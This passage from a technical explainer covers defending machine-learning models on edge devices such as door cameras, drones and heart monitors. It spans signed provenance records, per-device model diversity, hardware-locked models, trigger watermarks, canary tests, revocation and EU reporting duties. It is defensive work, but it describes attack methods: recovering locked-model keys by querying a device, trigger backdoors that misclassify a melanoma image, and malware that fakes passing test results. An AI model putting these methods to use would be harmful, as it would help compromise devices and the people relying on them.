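3. The conversion record links a quantized model to the original, names the conversion tool and lists the rounding error in each layer.
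4. The deployment record ties the model to a particular installation, its hardware attestation and a key for signing answers.
5. The answer record contains hashes of the request, the answer and the weights, along with a time and a sequence number.

Someone who doubts an answer can follow these records back to the training data. The conversion record would verifiably connect a quantized model to the original, which ordinary model signing does not do. Sharif suggests rejecting a conversion with unusually large errors. That might catch a crude change, but probably not the quantization backdoor described earlier, which relies on ordinary rounding errors.

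As written, the proposal would be hard to use on the door camera. Its examples are large language models on cloud servers, and it sends signatures in the headers of web responses. A recipient downloads the provider's public keys from a website and normally rejects an answer more than five minutes old. An offline door controller would need stored keys and a reliable clock.

More importantly, the proposal's chain does not cover sensors or preprocessing. The answer record includes a hash of the request the model received, but if malware replaces the camera's picture before it reaches the model, every signature in the chain will still be valid. VECODI covers that step, at least against software attacks, but keeps no record of training or conversion, so the two would work better together.

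The proposal is also an individual draft from March 2026 by a single author, and the IETF has not adopted it. A company could use its list of records now, but should not expect other companies' products to be able to read them.

### Giving someone responsibility for each hand-off

A door controller can limit the damage from a wrong or forged answer by treating it as a request that it can refuse. Microsoft recommends placing a simple program with fixed rules between a model and any action it can trigger. For the door camera, the controller could accept requests only for the front door, unlock it at most once every ten seconds, and also require a code at night. These rules apply whether the model made a mistake or malware changed its answer, but they cannot stop a forged request that looks normal.

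Microsoft also advises companies to decide who is responsible for each release of a key, model or credential. Applying this advice to the table would make the publisher responsible for key release, the camera maker for the accelerator and the building's owner for the controller's rules. The connection from the image sensor is most likely to be left out, because the publisher's weights are safe without it and the owner cannot add it after buying the camera. The owner would have to ask for it in the purchase contract, along with signed answers that the door controller can check.

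## Containing the damage when one device is lost

A buyer with enough time and equipment will probably extract a key or part of the model from a security camera, or train an imitation on the model's outputs. Oesch and colleagues advise makers to assume this will happen and to limit how useful the stolen material is. If the maker has sold 200,000 cameras, the main concern is how much opening one helps an attacker compromise the other 199,999.

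### Credentials for one device only

The simplest measure is to give each camera its own credentials, the keys it uses to identify itself to the maker's servers. If those keys are stolen, the maker can block them without cutting off other cameras.

Each credential should also permit only what the device needs. A camera needs to upload its own video and fetch its own updates, but not to read another household's video. Oesch and colleagues add that no device in the field should be able to sign a release for the fleet.

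Separate credentials do not help if all the cameras have the same firmware flaw. An attacker can find the flaw on a camera at home and then use it over the internet against the others, possibly without any credentials.

### A different model on every device

Two papers from October 2026, by overlapping teams, describe methods that give each device a slightly different model, so that an adversarial input made with one stolen copy is less likely to work on the rest of the fleet.

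*Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes VeilNN, which adds, splits and merges parts of the network and alters its weights. *Mind Your Boundaries* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proposes BMO, which changes only the weights. BMO treats each row of weights as an arrow, keeps its length and randomly changes its direction. For example, the row (3, 4), which has length 5, might become (3.41, 3.66). The idea is that answers to ordinary inputs depend mostly on the lengths, while adversarial inputs exploit the directions.

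| | VeilNN | BMO |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked on other devices, on average | 49.19% | 68.68% |
| Attacks blocked if the attacker has the original model | About 20% | At most 45.99% |
| Accuracy lost on ordinary inputs | About 3.3% | About 1.1% |
| What counts as a successful attack | Any wrong answer | The particular wrong answer the attacker wanted |

The last row makes BMO's lead hard to interpret, because forcing one particular mistake is harder than causing any mistake. BMO's results also vary by task: against a stronger attack, it blocked 62% to 90% of attempts on handwritten digits but only 39% to 62% on ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photos. Accuracy fell by 2% to 3.3% in those tests.

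The obvious alternative is to retrain the model separately for each device. In the VeilNN tests, this blocked 30% to 44% of attacks, depending on their strength, while VeilNN blocked 35% to 57%. Adversarial training blocked none, apparently because the test used inputs that already fooled one copy of the model, and such inputs must also fool an identical copy. Adversarial training can still make these inputs harder to find.

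Even if BMO's average held for the cameras, one adversarial input would still work on about 63,000 of them. An attacker could also try several inputs on the same camera.

The low figures for an attacker with the original model matter even if that model never leaks from the maker. BMO adds independent noise to the same weights for each copy, so averaging several copies brings an attacker closer to the original. Averaging copies from three cameras would reduce the noise to roughly 58% of its size, and from 100 cameras to about a tenth. VeilNN's changes to the layers are meant to make copies harder to compare. Oesch and colleagues recommend measuring protection at different numbers of captured devices, which would show how quickly it fades.

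Diversity also complicates packaging. BMO needs no retraining, but the maker would have to sign and track 200,000 different model files and could not test each one as thoroughly as a single release.

### Models that need a key from the chip

A hardware-locked model is supposed to work only on an authorized chip, making a copied file useless elsewhere. Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020) proposed the HPNN design in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*. The chip stores a secret key, and each bit of the key controls one neuron, a unit that adds up weighted inputs. If the bit is 1, the chip reverses the sign of the neuron's total before the ReLU step. The developer trains the model with these reversals in place. Without the key, accuracy fell by 73% to 80%.

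In the 2024 paper *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues recovered the key without reading it from the chip. Their attacker has the locked weights and a working device, and can send the device any input and see its output scores.

Suppose a neuron's total is 2x − 6, which is zero when x is 3. The attacker compares the device's outputs for x = 3 and x = 3.1. If the key bit is 0, the total rises to 0.2, passes through ReLU and changes the output. If the bit is 1, the total becomes −0.2, ReLU turns it into zero, and the output stays the same. The attacker recovers the bits layer by layer. Where this comparison doesn't work, the attacker estimates the bits by training on the device's outputs and then checks them.

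The attack recovered every bit in all 12 tests. The slowest test took about 1.9 hours. The most queries used in any test was 122,744. A camera processing 10 images a second would answer that many in 3.4 hours, if the attacker could feed it images directly and read its scores.

The larger networks worked almost as well without the correct key. With 196 neurons locked, random wrong keys lowered the average accuracy of ResNet, an image classifier, only from 95.2% to 94.9%. This is probably because 196 neurons are a small part of such a network, so the much larger losses in the original HPNN paper may depend on locking a larger share of the neurons.

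HPNN also needs somewhere safe to keep the key. *RBNN* (2021) describes an alternative for cheaper devices that derives the key from the start-up pattern of the chip's SRAM. It also notes that HPNN's developer must know the key during training. If a maker uses one key for the whole fleet for that reason, an attacker who recovers it from one camera can unlock the model on all of them.

DeepAttest, by Chen, Fu and colleagues, restricts the device instead of the model, using a TEE to ensure that the hardware runs only models with that device's fingerprint. This could stop someone from loading a substitute model onto a camera, but a thief can still run a stolen model on other hardware. Restricting either the device or the model doesn't stop an attacker from querying a working device and training an imitation.

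### Marking a model to trace a leak

A watermark helps an owner prove that a suspect model is a stolen copy. One kind hides a pattern in the weights, so the owner needs access to the suspect model's weights to check for it. Another makes the model give unusual answers to secret trigger inputs, which the owner can check through ordinary queries.

*THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets an app store add this second kind of watermark to a finished app. The tool extracts the model, rebuilds it in an editable form, calculates new weights that respond to the trigger, and puts the model back. It marked 327 of 403 Android apps (81%). The other apps resisted repackaging or used decryption code the tool could not handle.

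How much the watermark reduces accuracy depends on the data available. In separate laboratory tests with the models' full training datasets, THEMIS's own marking method reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. When the label data was missing and the tool had to create substitute images, accuracy fell by as much as 12.76 points, from 88.06% to 75.30% for a traffic-sign model. An app store usually doesn't have the developer's training data, so the larger loss is a concern. The 327 successes show that the apps kept running and responded to the trigger, but not that they stayed equally accurate.

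To check a suspect model, the app store sends it trigger inputs and claims a match if at least 40% produce the expected answers. This threshold separated 100 marked models from 100 unmarked ones.

A trigger watermark is a backdoor. In one skin-cancer app, adding the trigger to a melanoma image made the model classify it as "vascular lesion". Anyone who discovered the trigger could use it on every phone with that app.

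The THEMIS watermark survived three attacks that copied the model from its outputs. THEMIS did not test fine-tuning or pruning, on the grounds that phone models do not support them. That assumption looks weak, since THEMIS makes these models editable and tools such as REOM can restore their gradients.

#### Finding out which device leaked

If every camera has the same watermark, a match identifies the maker but not the camera the model was taken from. Tracing a leak requires a different fingerprint in each camera's copy of the model. For 200,000 cameras, the fingerprint needs at least 18 bits, which allow 262,144 combinations. In practice it needs more, because with only 18 bits a single misread bit could point to another customer's camera.

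The fingerprint also has to survive retraining and attackers who compare several copies to find the differences. In a fleet of 200,000 cameras, a check that wrongly matches one innocent camera in 10,000 will produce about 20 false suspects, so a match should start an investigation rather than settle it. The fingerprint also cannot reveal a thief who never lets anyone else query the model.

### Testing devices with known answers

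Besides testing a new model before a camera switches to it, a maker can keep sending devices inputs with known correct outputs, often called canaries, and investigate any device that returns a wrong output. But these tests can easily miss a hidden trigger.

*Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators* (2023) reports an attack in which a malicious key for a locked accelerator lowered accuracy by 74% on trigger inputs but by only 1.7% on other inputs.

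Suppose a trigger fires on one input in a million, and the maker chooses N test inputs at random. The chance of hitting the trigger at least once is:

```
1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^N
```

| Random tests | Chance of hitting the trigger |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 3 million | 95% |

One camera could run three million tests in about three and a half days, or a maker could run them on faster computers before release. Noticing the trigger is harder than running the tests, because a model that is right 99% of the time would make about 30,000 ordinary mistakes, and the trigger would cause only about three more wrong answers.

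Real triggers can also be much rarer than one in a million. If a trigger is an exact 8-by-8 pattern of black and white pixels in one corner, a random pattern there has about a 1 in 18 billion billion chance of matching it. Even 200,000 cameras, each testing 10 images a second, would need around 290,000 years on average to find it.

Malware on a compromised device can also fake a passing result. It could keep a copy of the approved model, recognize test inputs because they come from the maker's server rather than the camera, and run the approved model on them. An attacker who has extracted the model can also compute the correct answers in advance. Using new test images each time prevents malware from memorizing old ones, but doesn't fix either problem.

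Oesch and colleagues consider canary tests most useful against a backdoor in an official release, since signatures and attestation will both accept that release. The device is then running the maker's own software, which should handle the tests like any other input unless the attacker also altered that software.

### Cutting off a device and restoring it

Once a maker knows that a camera is compromised, it can revoke the camera's credentials and refuse it new models, keys and access to online services, but the attacker keeps anything already copied. Replacing the model on the other cameras may help against adversarial inputs made with the stolen copy, but the retraining results above suggest that many of those inputs would still work.

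Recovery has to start with the cause. If the attacker used a firmware flaw, the maker needs to fix it across the fleet before issuing new credentials, or the attacker can steal those too. The repaired camera should then show through attestation that it runs the fixed software. But if someone has read the camera's permanent hardware key, a report signed with that key no longer proves what software the camera is running, and replacing the camera may be the only safe option.

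#### What a disconnected device may keep doing

A camera that is offline won't receive a revocation notice, and a server cannot tell whether it has been stolen or is in a house with a broken router. The maker therefore has to decide in advance what a device may do when nobody can verify it. These are possible rules:

| Device | Keep doing | Stop doing |
|---|---|---|
| Security camera | Record to local storage | Unlock doors or receive new model keys |
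| Drone in flight | Avoid obstacles and land safely | Start another mission |
| Heart monitor | Measure and sound local alarms | Change the settings of other medical equipment |

These rules work only if the part of the device that enforces them has not been compromised, so a server or another machine, such as a door controller, should enforce them where possible.

#### The cost of a false alarm

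Suppose 10 of 100,000 heart monitors are compromised. A check that detects nine of them but also flags 0.1% of the healthy monitors will raise about 109 alarms, about 100 of them false. If the maker automatically switches off every flagged monitor, it will stop nine compromised devices, but about 100 patients will lose a working one.

A better response is to keep the local alarms running, block the monitor's access to other systems, and tell the patient or hospital to arrange a replacement. The replacement has to be quick because a compromised monitor could still miss a dangerous heartbeat. The maker might accept more false detections of compromise when the response only delays an update than when it interrupts monitoring.

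The right response for a drone depends on whether it is in the air. Keeping it grounded before takeoff does little harm. During flight, switching off the motors could injure someone, but letting a hijacked drone continue could be just as dangerous. Oesch and colleagues warn that quarantining a healthy drone or interrupting a heart monitor can do as much harm as an attack.

### Legal duties after the sale

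Makers that sell connected products in the European Union now have legal deadlines for reporting some of these problems. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, since September 11, 2026, they have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the deadlines:

- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem
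- a full notification within 72 hours
- a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident

The reports go to a designated national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through one online platform. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), open-source software stewards also have reporting duties, to the extent that they help develop such products.

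The law's wider product requirements do not apply until December 11, 2027, according to Ravia and Hammer's *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11* (2026). *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a page from Ireland's national cybersecurity center (NCSC), says manufacturers are responsible for handling vulnerabilities throughout a product's life. A maker designing a camera now should therefore plan how to deliver security updates for years after selling it.

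The reporting rules may not cover every model theft. *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) quotes the act's definition of an actively exploited vulnerability, which requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited it "without permission of the system's owner". A buyer who extracts the model from their own camera owns the system, so the extraction alone may not meet the definition. If the buyer then uses the same flaw to break into a neighbor's camera, that probably does meet it.

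Brombach explains that an incident in the maker's own development environment is also relevant if it could lead to a compromise of products in use. The theft of a key that signs camera updates would plausibly qualify, even before the attacker sends out a malicious update.
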